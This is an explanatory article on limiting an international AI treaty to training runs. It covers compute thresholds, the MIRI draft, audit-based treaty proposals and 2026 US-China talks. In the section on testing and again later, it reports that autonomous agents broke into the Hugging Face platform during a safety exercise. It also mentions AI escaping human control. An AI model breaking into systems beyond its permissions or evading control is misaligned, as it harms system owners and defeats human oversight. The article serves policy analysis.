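# Limiting an International AI Treaty to Training and Leaving Deployment to National Law

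## Training, deployment and who could regulate each

Training is the very large computation that sets the numbers inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and deployment is the use of the model afterward. A training-only treaty would regulate large training runs and leave deployment to national law. Its supporters argue that training happens in a few places where outsiders can observe it, whereas deployment happens in many places, differs from sector to sector and raises political questions that governments prefer to settle at home. Critics reply that such a treaty would not address most of the harm that AI does.

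A model passes through at least five steps before it reaches the public, though both camps speak of two stages. Different people act at each step, and several could count as either training or deployment under a treaty.

### One model from start to finish

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also known as weights) on 17 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the computer compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, which for this model gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP.

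*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how much hardware such a total requires. One Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, the example run would take 10,000 of these chips a little over five weeks. Real runs reach only part of the peak rate, and newer chips are several times faster, so these figures are only a guide to scale. The developer trains the model in its own data centre or in one rented from a cloud company.

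Developers then post-train the model. In fine-tuning, the model learns from a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. On the same 10,000 chips, that would take between nine hours and five days. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so this range is probably too low for the newest models. Other companies also fine-tune models that they did not pre-train, often many times over.

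Testing does not change the model's parameters. The developer's staff, contractors or a government institute run the model and record what it can do and what it refuses. Running a model to produce outputs is called inference, and it takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from the example model takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, less than one second of a single A100's peak output, although holding the weights in memory would require several such chips.

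Developers often deploy a model internally before any public release. Their employees may use it to write code or run experiments on company machines.

Use outside the developer involves more people. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer from the deployer, who serves the model to others, and the end user, who sends it requests. Others may fine-tune the model or build a scaffold for it, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. One company can fill several of these roles, or they can be split among firms and individuals in different countries. Models can run in a cloud provider's data centres, and compressed models can run on a consumer's own machine. Each answer takes far less compute than the training run, but about 50 billion answers of 1,000 tokens would use as much compute as the example model's pre-training.

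### Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run or the resulting model. FLOP measures the total computation used in the run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. Regulators can use either. The United States once had reporting rules for training runs above a given total and for computing clusters above a given speed. The cluster rule applied to anyone who owned such a cluster, whether they meant to train models on it or only to run them.

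Most discussion concerns two thresholds for training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, or about a year of computing on the 10,000 chips in the example. It required companies to tell the government about such training runs, report how they secured the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU threshold remains in force. Heim and Koessler note that an early draft of a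 Chinese AI law also used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI".

A company could train a model of any size in Brussels or in California if it met the duties that applied above the threshold. The threshold identified which models deserved attention, and Heim and Koessler defend it only for that purpose. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, but they call it a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for its risk. They think closer tests of the models it identifies should decide which precautions each one needs. A treaty that banned training above a certain amount of compute would rely much more heavily on the same measure.

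A rule with a training threshold can also regulate what happens after training. The EU threshold uses training compute to decide who is covered, but some of the duties, such as reporting serious incidents, continue after release. A training-only treaty would also use training compute to select the models, but would confine its duties to the training stage. Ansari finds that neither the European nor the American threshold attaches any duty to the amount of computation a model uses during inference.

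A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in training runs grew about fourfold a year, or tenfold in some twenty months. Better algorithms meanwhile let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. There are also reasons to raise it, since models just above it may prove harmless and cheaper computing may bring small firms under duties meant for large ones. A legislature or an agency can revise the threshold fairly easily, but states that have written it into a treaty would all need to agree on a procedure for revising it.

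### Ways of dividing the task

Governments could share out the two stages in several ways. The table gives the four that come up most in this debate.

| Allocation | Who sets the rules for training | Who sets the rules for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training-only treaty | States jointly, by treaty | Each state, by national law |
| Full-lifecycle treaty | States jointly, by treaty | States jointly, by treaty |
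| No treaty | Each state | Each state |
| International standards, national regulators | An international body writes standards; national regulators apply them | The same |

A treaty on training need not ban anything. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes one such proposal, which it attributes to discussions among computer scientists. A developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would check that notice before granting access. At first, the rule would cover only large training runs. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, is stricter and would put an upper limit on training.

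The full-lifecycle treaty and the system of common standards may have exactly the same scope, but they differ in who deals with a company that breaks the rules. Under common standards, the national regulator still does this, and the international body at most checks whether it does. European Union law fits none of the rows neatly. It binds 27 states on both training and deployment, and no one outside the Union has agreed to it, though foreign companies that sell there must comply.

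### Steps near the line

The most explicit disagreement is over whether post-training should count towards the compute threshold. A recital of the EU AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before its deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text or other material that a model produces for training). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws, the known statistical relations between computation and performance, are based on pre-training. They add that fine-tuning is too small to change the total much, and that a regulator could hardly remeasure a model each time a downstream firm adjusted it. They also concede that improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

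Post-training changes a model's parameters, so it is training in the ordinary sense of the word, and a treaty that left it out would have to say so. The argument that post-training is too small to count was sound for the models of 2024 but has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown. Counting post-training compute is still difficult in practice. However, if a treaty counts only pre-training, a developer can stop just under the limit and do the rest of the work in post-training, where the compute is not counted.

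Testing is harder to classify as training or deployment, because it happens before release but technically consists of inference. It also carries risks of its own. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise. A treaty whose duties ended with the last change to the parameters would not have applied to them. The European rules and the former American order both required developers above the threshold to test their models or share test results, so there is some precedent for treating testing as an extension of training.

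If "deployment" means release to the public, a company could use a powerful model internally for months without deploying it, and neither a training-only treaty nor a national law on products would apply during that time. Ansari, relying on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, reports that the EU AI Act does cover systems that a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but that the duties for running such systems remain undeveloped. Internal use can also count as training. If a developer uses one model to write training data for the next, the European method of counting treats that work as part of the next model's training.

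Finally, a model's weights can be transferred. A developer may license them to a partner, publish them for anyone to download, or lose them to a thief. Copying the weights takes practically no FLOP, so a training threshold does not cover it, yet the recipient gets what the training run produced and can fine-tune the copy to remove safeguards the developer trained into it. The American order and the EU AI Act both tied the protection of weights to the training threshold. Neither settles whether a training-only treaty should also restrict the deliberate sharing of weights, which many governments would regard as a matter of trade or open research.

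### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty limiting the training of AI models appears to be in force. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have announced no negotiations on one, though they have begun to discuss related subjects.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for about eight hours and discussed a way of notifying each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In both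 official texts, its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with a further exchange in or by November. Trump told reporters afterwards that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither country joined the 20 countries and the European Union whose leaders had called that month for control of frontier models.

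On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgement in command at the next round. They would also compare methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such testing is one of the disputed steps, since it comes after the parameters are set and before the public has the model. Officials were still working out the agenda and the list of participants when the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) gave the date of the round as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Whether the session took place, and with what result, is unconfirmed.

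Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and to allow no autonomous systems for major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would restrict how AI is used but not how it is trained. So far, no written statement from the talks has included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked more generally for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", a change of tone for him, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)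 found no detail on what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

Even the incident channel depends on domestic laws that are not yet fully in place. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need a threshold for sharing those reports with each other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

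The United States has so far acted alone on computing hardware, which a training-only treaty would have to govern. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China objected. Such chips can both train and run models, so the restriction affects both training and deployment.

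## The case for confining a treaty to training

The argument for a training-only treaty has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Only a few organisations train frontier models, the most capable models of their time.
2. These organisations need specialised hardware, which governments can find and count.
3. A rule on training takes effect before there is a finished model for anyone to copy.
4. A dangerous model built in one state threatens people in all the others.
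5. Rules on deployment reach into speech, work, health and policing, on which states differ.
6. States can conclude a narrow treaty more easily than a wide one.

Therefore, states should regulate the training of frontier models by treaty and leave deployment to national law.

Premises 1 to 4 support regulating training internationally, but only premises 5 and 6 support limiting the treaty to training. Without those two, the argument would support a full-lifecycle treaty equally well. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that national law can handle any harm that remains once training is under control.

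### Few developers and countable hardware

According to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, foundation models (large general-purpose models) are both the most dangerous type of AI and the easiest to regulate. Building them takes data centres full of chips that only governments and major AI companies can obtain in large quantities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that only a few companies have the necessary computing power.

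Few developers train models this large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the same work, from May 2026, gives about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. There are fewer developers than models, since the large companies have each trained several.

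The number of developers a treaty would cover depends on its threshold, and treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^21 FLOP in about 18 hours. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A treaty with a threshold that low would cover a great many organisations, so the first premise holds only for the higher thresholds.

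The claim about hardware is better supported. *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists four properties that make large-scale computing useful to regulators. It is detectable, because big data centres are hard to hide; it is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell or rent chips to a particular customer; it is quantifiable; and its supply chain is highly concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make those chips, and two or three firms dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. A government that wants to know where new chips go therefore has only a handful of companies to ask. Knowing where the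 chips are does not reveal what they are used for, which is harder to verify.

### Before there are copies

A training run happens once, in a known set of buildings, so an inspector can stop it, but nobody can recall copies of the weights after the developer publishes them. Because many existing models above their proposed limit have openly available weights, Scher and colleagues would leave people free to use those models and would try only to prevent large further training.

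This reasoning works only if the treaty comes into force before anyone trains a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues write that if a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe through inference, or automate much of AI research, governments would need controls on both inference and training, and the controls on inference would be more invasive. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence, but that judgement is now more than a year old. Agents have since broken into Hugging Face, though they did much less damage than the kind of catastrophe Scher and colleagues have in mind would do.

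### A threat to every state

A national rule on training would not be enough if another country could build the same model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scholefield and colleagues add that competition can lead each state to neglect safety, and that states need each other's help to check compliance because the hardware supply chain is global.

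They also point out that harm from AI crosses borders, but this is true of deployment too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies often deploy a system outside the country where it was developed, and that the harm may occur in yet another place. This is at least as good a reason for international rules on use. A treaty on training alone is justified only if the harm would be so large or so hard to reverse that no state could contain it afterwards. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, would plausibly lead to human extinction. A government that shares this belief has a strong reason to put training first, while one more worried about fraud or surveillance has much less reason.

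### One model and three regulators

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to decide which patients a doctor should see first, an employer uses it to rank job applicants, and a news site uses it to summarise the day's reports. The weights are identical in all three cases, but quite different laws apply to each use.

A regulator of medical devices would want clinical evidence that the model does not overlook urgent cases, and would ask who is responsible for mistakes. An employment or equality authority would ask whether the model ranks women or minorities lower without good reason, and whether the employer can explain a rejection. The news summaries might be handled by a media regulator, or by courts applying defamation and copyright law. In some countries, officials who decide what the press may publish would also oversee them.

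States organise health care in different ways, protect different groups against discrimination and have very different ideas of what a newspaper may print. One government may regard face recognition in public places as ordinary police work and another as an abuse. A single treaty article on deployment would have to settle these differences or be too general to settle them. Training a model, by comparison, is one event, and a treaty can describe its size with one number.

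*International AI Safety Report 2026* lists drawbacks of international coordination that support this premise. Coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments, and makes it harder for a country to adapt its rules to its own culture, economy and institutions.

Differences between states also cause problems. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of shared technical standards for AI, notes that one jurisdiction may class a system as low risk while another classes it as high risk. Companies then face duplicate assessments and uncertainty about how to comply. The paper proposes a standard label that records comparable measurements of bias, energy use and the origin of the data. Each regulator could read the same label and still apply its own rules. States could therefore agree on how to measure a system even if they disagree about what to permit in a hospital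 or a newsroom.

Some uses also do not belong to a sector in this way. Governments may disagree about AI in hiring, but few would defend a right to use it to attack another country's power grid. MIRI's proposed path to adopting its own treaty starts with a joint American and Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Like the military agreement that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, this commitment restricts use, and in MIRI's plan it comes before any limit on training.

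### How much a narrow treaty asks

A treaty on fewer subjects gives negotiators fewer things to disagree about, but states also care how much it demands of them. The first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, was broad, covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Scholefield and colleagues list it among the efforts that many researchers consider insufficient.

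A framework convention usually starts with general obligations and leaves the details to later protocols, as the United Nations climate convention did. States can therefore join before they have agreed on anything difficult. A hard limit on training is narrow, but it would require the United States and China to give up the activity in which they most want to lead. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The sixth premise therefore holds only if the two treaties being compared are equally strict.

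### The MIRI draft

MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and his co-authors, published the most detailed text of such a treaty in November 2025. The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially make up its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would carry out the technical work, subject to a veto by either country. The central rules would limit the computation used in a training run.

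| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Permitted without oversight |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Permitted with advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the former American order. The example model with 100 billion parameters would take ten times the limit to train. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also over the limit. To leave a margin for better algorithms, Scher and colleagues set the limit below the computation used to train frontier models. They would rather limit a model's abilities than its training computation, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

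The draft counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, along with pre-training, so developers cannot avoid the limits by moving work into post-training. The separate limit on post-training is meant for models that existed before the agreement. Any further training of such a model counts as post-training, so a company could adjust the model but could not carry out a very large new training effort to improve it.

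For runs between the two main thresholds, the developer would hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total FLOP. It could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft's commentary describes these runs as requiring "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the article. MIRI's later summary keeps the approval requirement.

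A limit on hardware backs up the limits on training. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Scher and colleagues derive the number 16 from the time a hidden training run would take. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit precision. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. An undeclared cluster of that size could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but it would need two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which would make such a run impractical.

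To keep the thresholds up to date, the head of the technical body could change one immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

The draft would otherwise leave current uses of AI alone. Companies could keep running existing models, including services like today's ChatGPT, and chip factories could keep producing under supervision. The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, even above the upper limit. Scher and colleagues think continued access to chips would give countries a reason to join, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

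### Where the draft goes beyond training

Article I departs slightly from a training-only treaty by prohibiting the deployment of superintelligence as well as its development. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If the limits on training worked, there would be no such system to deploy, so the deployment ban would matter only if those limits failed.

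The checks on chip use in Article VII extend even to data centres that claim to do only inference, because inspectors have to rule out secret training there. The permitted methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating a declared computation to see whether it gives the same result. The technical body could also restrict the connections between chips, because training with the methods of 2025 needs much more bandwidth than inference. Operators would have to switch off any chips that the inspectors could not verify.

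None of this governs how a hospital uses a model for triage, and in that sense deployment remains a matter for national law. But a company that only runs models would have foreign inspectors in its building. Military and intelligence agencies might also own clusters above the limit. Scher and colleagues propose less intrusive checks for such sites and admit that other members might think this unfair. A treaty that doesn't regulate speech or policing can still be politically sensitive because of where its inspectors need to go.

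Article VIII restricts research, which comes before training. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training a model across many scattered sites, alternatives to machine learning, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The technical body would decide which of the restricted research to monitor and which to ban. To check compliance, officials might interview researchers and track where they work.

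Scher and colleagues expect objections to this article and defend it by estimating that algorithmic progress has cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 chips outside any monitored site could train it in about a week. Some advances come faster, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. Without limits on research, the limits on training would gradually stop working, so anyone who relies on the computation threshold for more than a few years has to lower it repeatedly or slow the research.

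The most developed proposal for controlling training has rules that extend to research before the training run and data centres after it, so it is not strictly a training-only treaty. Scher and colleagues also warn that methods which make better use of inference could undermine the agreement, and they describe OpenAI's o-series models as an early sign of this.

### Audits in place of a ban

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would allow large training runs unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. It would apply above a compute threshold, which they do not specify. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and could add other criteria. The treaty would ideally cover civilian and military models, and it would need both the United States and China as members.

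Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test a model at intervals during its development, with access to some or all of its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much computing each one used. If an institute concluded that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to ensure that the model's development paused.

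This proposal is closer to a training-only treaty than the MIRI draft is. It does not limit research or restrict how anyone uses a finished model. Its auditors would still consider deployment, asking whether criminals could misuse the model or people could lose control of it, but the remedy is a pause in development. If the danger was discovered only after release, the treaty would provide no way to withdraw the model. Scholefield and colleagues also want companies to report incidents of harm, but they present this as groundwork for the treaty, not as one of its provisions.

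The proposal restricts developers less than a fixed ban would, but it relies more on tests. Britain's institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is different from helping a beginner make a weapon. An institute could therefore pause a harmless project, or allow a dangerous one because it had not thought of the right test. The MIRI draft avoids this uncertainty by prohibiting every run above a certain size, including many that would have produced harmless models.

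Scholefield and colleagues leave the effects of AI on jobs, the environment and global inequality out of their review because the proposals they discuss do not directly address those effects. Critics object to training-only treaties on much the same grounds.

### Which problems need international rules

A treaty that divides work between states and an international body needs a way to decide which tasks go to each. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test with four factors, each of which gives states a reason to act together.

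The first factor is cross-border externalities, where activity in one country harms or benefits people in another. The second is regulatory arbitrage, where a firm moves to a country with weaker rules. The third is uneven governance capacity, since some states lack the staff, money or expertise to regulate AI on their own. The fourth is interoperability, the ability of different national systems to work together. Incompatible standards divide markets and can make safety measures less effective.

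Dennis and colleagues apply these factors to nine policy areas, which they group under data, computing and models. The table reports their findings but sorts the areas by the stage each mainly concerns.

| Policy area | Main stage | Benefit of international action |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight: checks on cloud companies and their customers | Training and deployment | Strong |
| Model evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Between training and release | Strong |
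| Risk management protocols: a developer's safety procedures | Both | Strong |
| Incident monitoring: records of failures and misuse | Mostly deployment | Strong |
| Content provenance: ways to trace AI-generated material | Deployment | Strong |
| Chip distribution: control over who receives chips | Before training and deployment | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance: records of where data came from | Mostly training | Lower or mixed |
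| Data privacy: protection of personal information | Both | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation: reduction of unfair differences in treatment | Both, with effects in deployment | Lower or mixed |

The findings on cloud companies and model evaluations support international rules on training. If only one country made its cloud companies check their customers, a developer could rent chips in another country instead. Evaluations are expensive and need specialists, so states without their own institutes would gain from sharing results. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty includes both measures.

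The findings on bias and privacy support leaving deployment to national law. When an employer's model ranks applicants unfairly, most of the people affected live under the same national law as the employer, and that law already defines illegal discrimination. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the study, recommends national rules or less international coordination for areas where internationalisation has lower or mixed benefits.

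Incident monitoring and content provenance do not fit the division, because they mainly concern deployment but benefit strongly from international action. If a triage model fails in one country, hospitals that use it elsewhere need to know. A false news summary can reach readers abroad within minutes, and a label identifying it as AI-generated is of little use to them if their software cannot read it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an international network for tracing AI-generated content, along with common procedures for investigating misuse. It takes the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as one model, since that treaty already provides for states to cooperate on enforcement and evidence.

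The result for chip distribution is a problem for supporters of a training-only treaty, who rely mainly on control over chips for enforcement. It counts less against the MIRI draft than it first appears to, because the four factors describe states' general incentives to cooperate. A government that feared extinction could want every large cluster inspected even if the ordinary benefits were mixed. For governments without that fear, the framework of Dennis and colleagues supports international oversight of cloud providers and model tests, but national rules on bias. It does not support leaving incident reporting or the tracing of AI-generated content to each state alone.

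## The rival positions: a wider treaty, certified national regulators, or rules on use alone

Several groups go further than Dennis and colleagues and reject the training-only treaty. Some want one treaty to cover a model from training to use. Others would leave enforcement to national regulators and have an international body check that those regulators do their job. Still others, including a large investor in AI companies, would leave training alone and regulate only what people do with finished models.

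### A treaty on both training and deployment

On 21 September 2026, as governments gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal for international oversight of AI. Its 22 original signatories are the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

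The signatories want AI companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

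The appeal is not itself binding, though The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described it as a demand for binding safety measures. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that it creates no UN agency, global testing regime or technical thresholds, all of which governments would still have to negotiate. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among the first signatories. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the appeal by the end of October.

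A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. It measures danger more directly than a FLOP count does. But governments could apply it only once they had a model to test, though an unfinished one would do. The institution would therefore do much of its work between training and release, a stage that a training-only treaty might not cover.

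Others asked for stricter duties in the following weeks. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, welcomed the leaders' appeals but thought them too slow. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called on every country to license AI systems twice, before development and before release, and to make company executives criminally liable for significant harm. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union to jointly refuse market access to companies that do not meet agreed safety requirements. The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes several layers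 of rules instead of one treaty, with international inspection only for the most capable systems.

| Proposal | Duties before release | Duties after release | Who would enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | Safety protocols, mandatory testing, independent evaluation | Shared reports of serious incidents | Not settled; perhaps a new institution |
| Aguirre | One licence before development and another before release | Liability for harm; exclusion from the market | Each country |
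| LaForge and Orr, as summarised by PYMNTS | Testing and independent audits | Common monitoring and reporting of incidents | A group of middle powers |
| The Indian Express | Testing above agreed capability thresholds | Mandatory reports of incidents across borders | National regulators, with international checks on computing for the most capable systems |

None of the proposals in the table would regulate how a hospital uses a model for triage or how an employer uses one to rank applicants. The duties they impose after release mostly concern reporting incidents and paying for the harm. The proposals therefore do not require states to agree on speech, work and health, which supporters of a training-only treaty argue states will never do. A treaty could add testing and incident reports to its rules on training and still leave those subjects to national law.

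Legal scholars have also argued for broad international rules. Executives of the leading AI companies spent much of September warning about their own technology. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that these warnings justify urgent international legal efforts. The warnings are a reason to act quickly, but they do not show which stage the law should regulate.

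*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether restraint is rational depends on how each government values the possible outcomes and what it expects the other to do, as a simple game shows. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, a race between them at 1, racing while the other holds back at 3, and holding back while the other races at 0. A government that is sure the other will hold back should do the same, since 4 is more than 3. One that is sure the other will race should also race, since 1 is more than 0. With these invented numbers, restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back. If racing alone were worth 5, each government would do better to race whatever the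 other did, and only a penalty for cheating could change that.

Inspections help in either case, because they make each side more confident of the other's restraint or make a penalty credible. This reasoning is about development, so it supports both a training-only treaty and a wider one. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also covers deployment, and claims that the whole process can be "constrained in ways that can be verified, reported, and independently audited". If this is right, supporters of a training-only treaty can no longer say that training is the only stage outsiders can check. Still, an auditor who examines a company's safety procedures relies more on what the company chooses to show than an inspector who counts chips does.

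The best argument for the wider treaty is that most countries will never train a frontier model, but all of them will use one. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained why he signed by saying that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A treaty on training alone would give a country like Kenya no incident reports and no help testing the models its banks and ministries had bought.

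One government's decisions about deployment can also affect users everywhere. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts how Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of its Mythos model, and the Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had to disable both models. A foreign hospital that relied on such a model would lose it immediately, and a treaty confined to training would give the hospital's government no say.

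### Why supporters of a training-only treaty are not persuaded

Testing before release may come too late, because a thief can already copy the weights and the developer can already use the model internally. The article in Persuasion, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, makes the strongest form of this objection. It argues that export controls and evaluations before deployment "fall far short" because a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives without human control. On this view, a licence before release is useful only as a backup if the licence before development has failed.

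Earlier attempts to agree on how states may use computers also went slowly. According to The Indian Express, a UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, including one against attacking other states' critical infrastructure. The group reached deadlock in 2016 and 2017 over self-defence and the law of war. The General Assembly then set up two rival processes, one backed by Russia and the other by the United States, and in 2021 both reaffirmed the 11 norms. A permanent mechanism followed, but the norms are still not binding.

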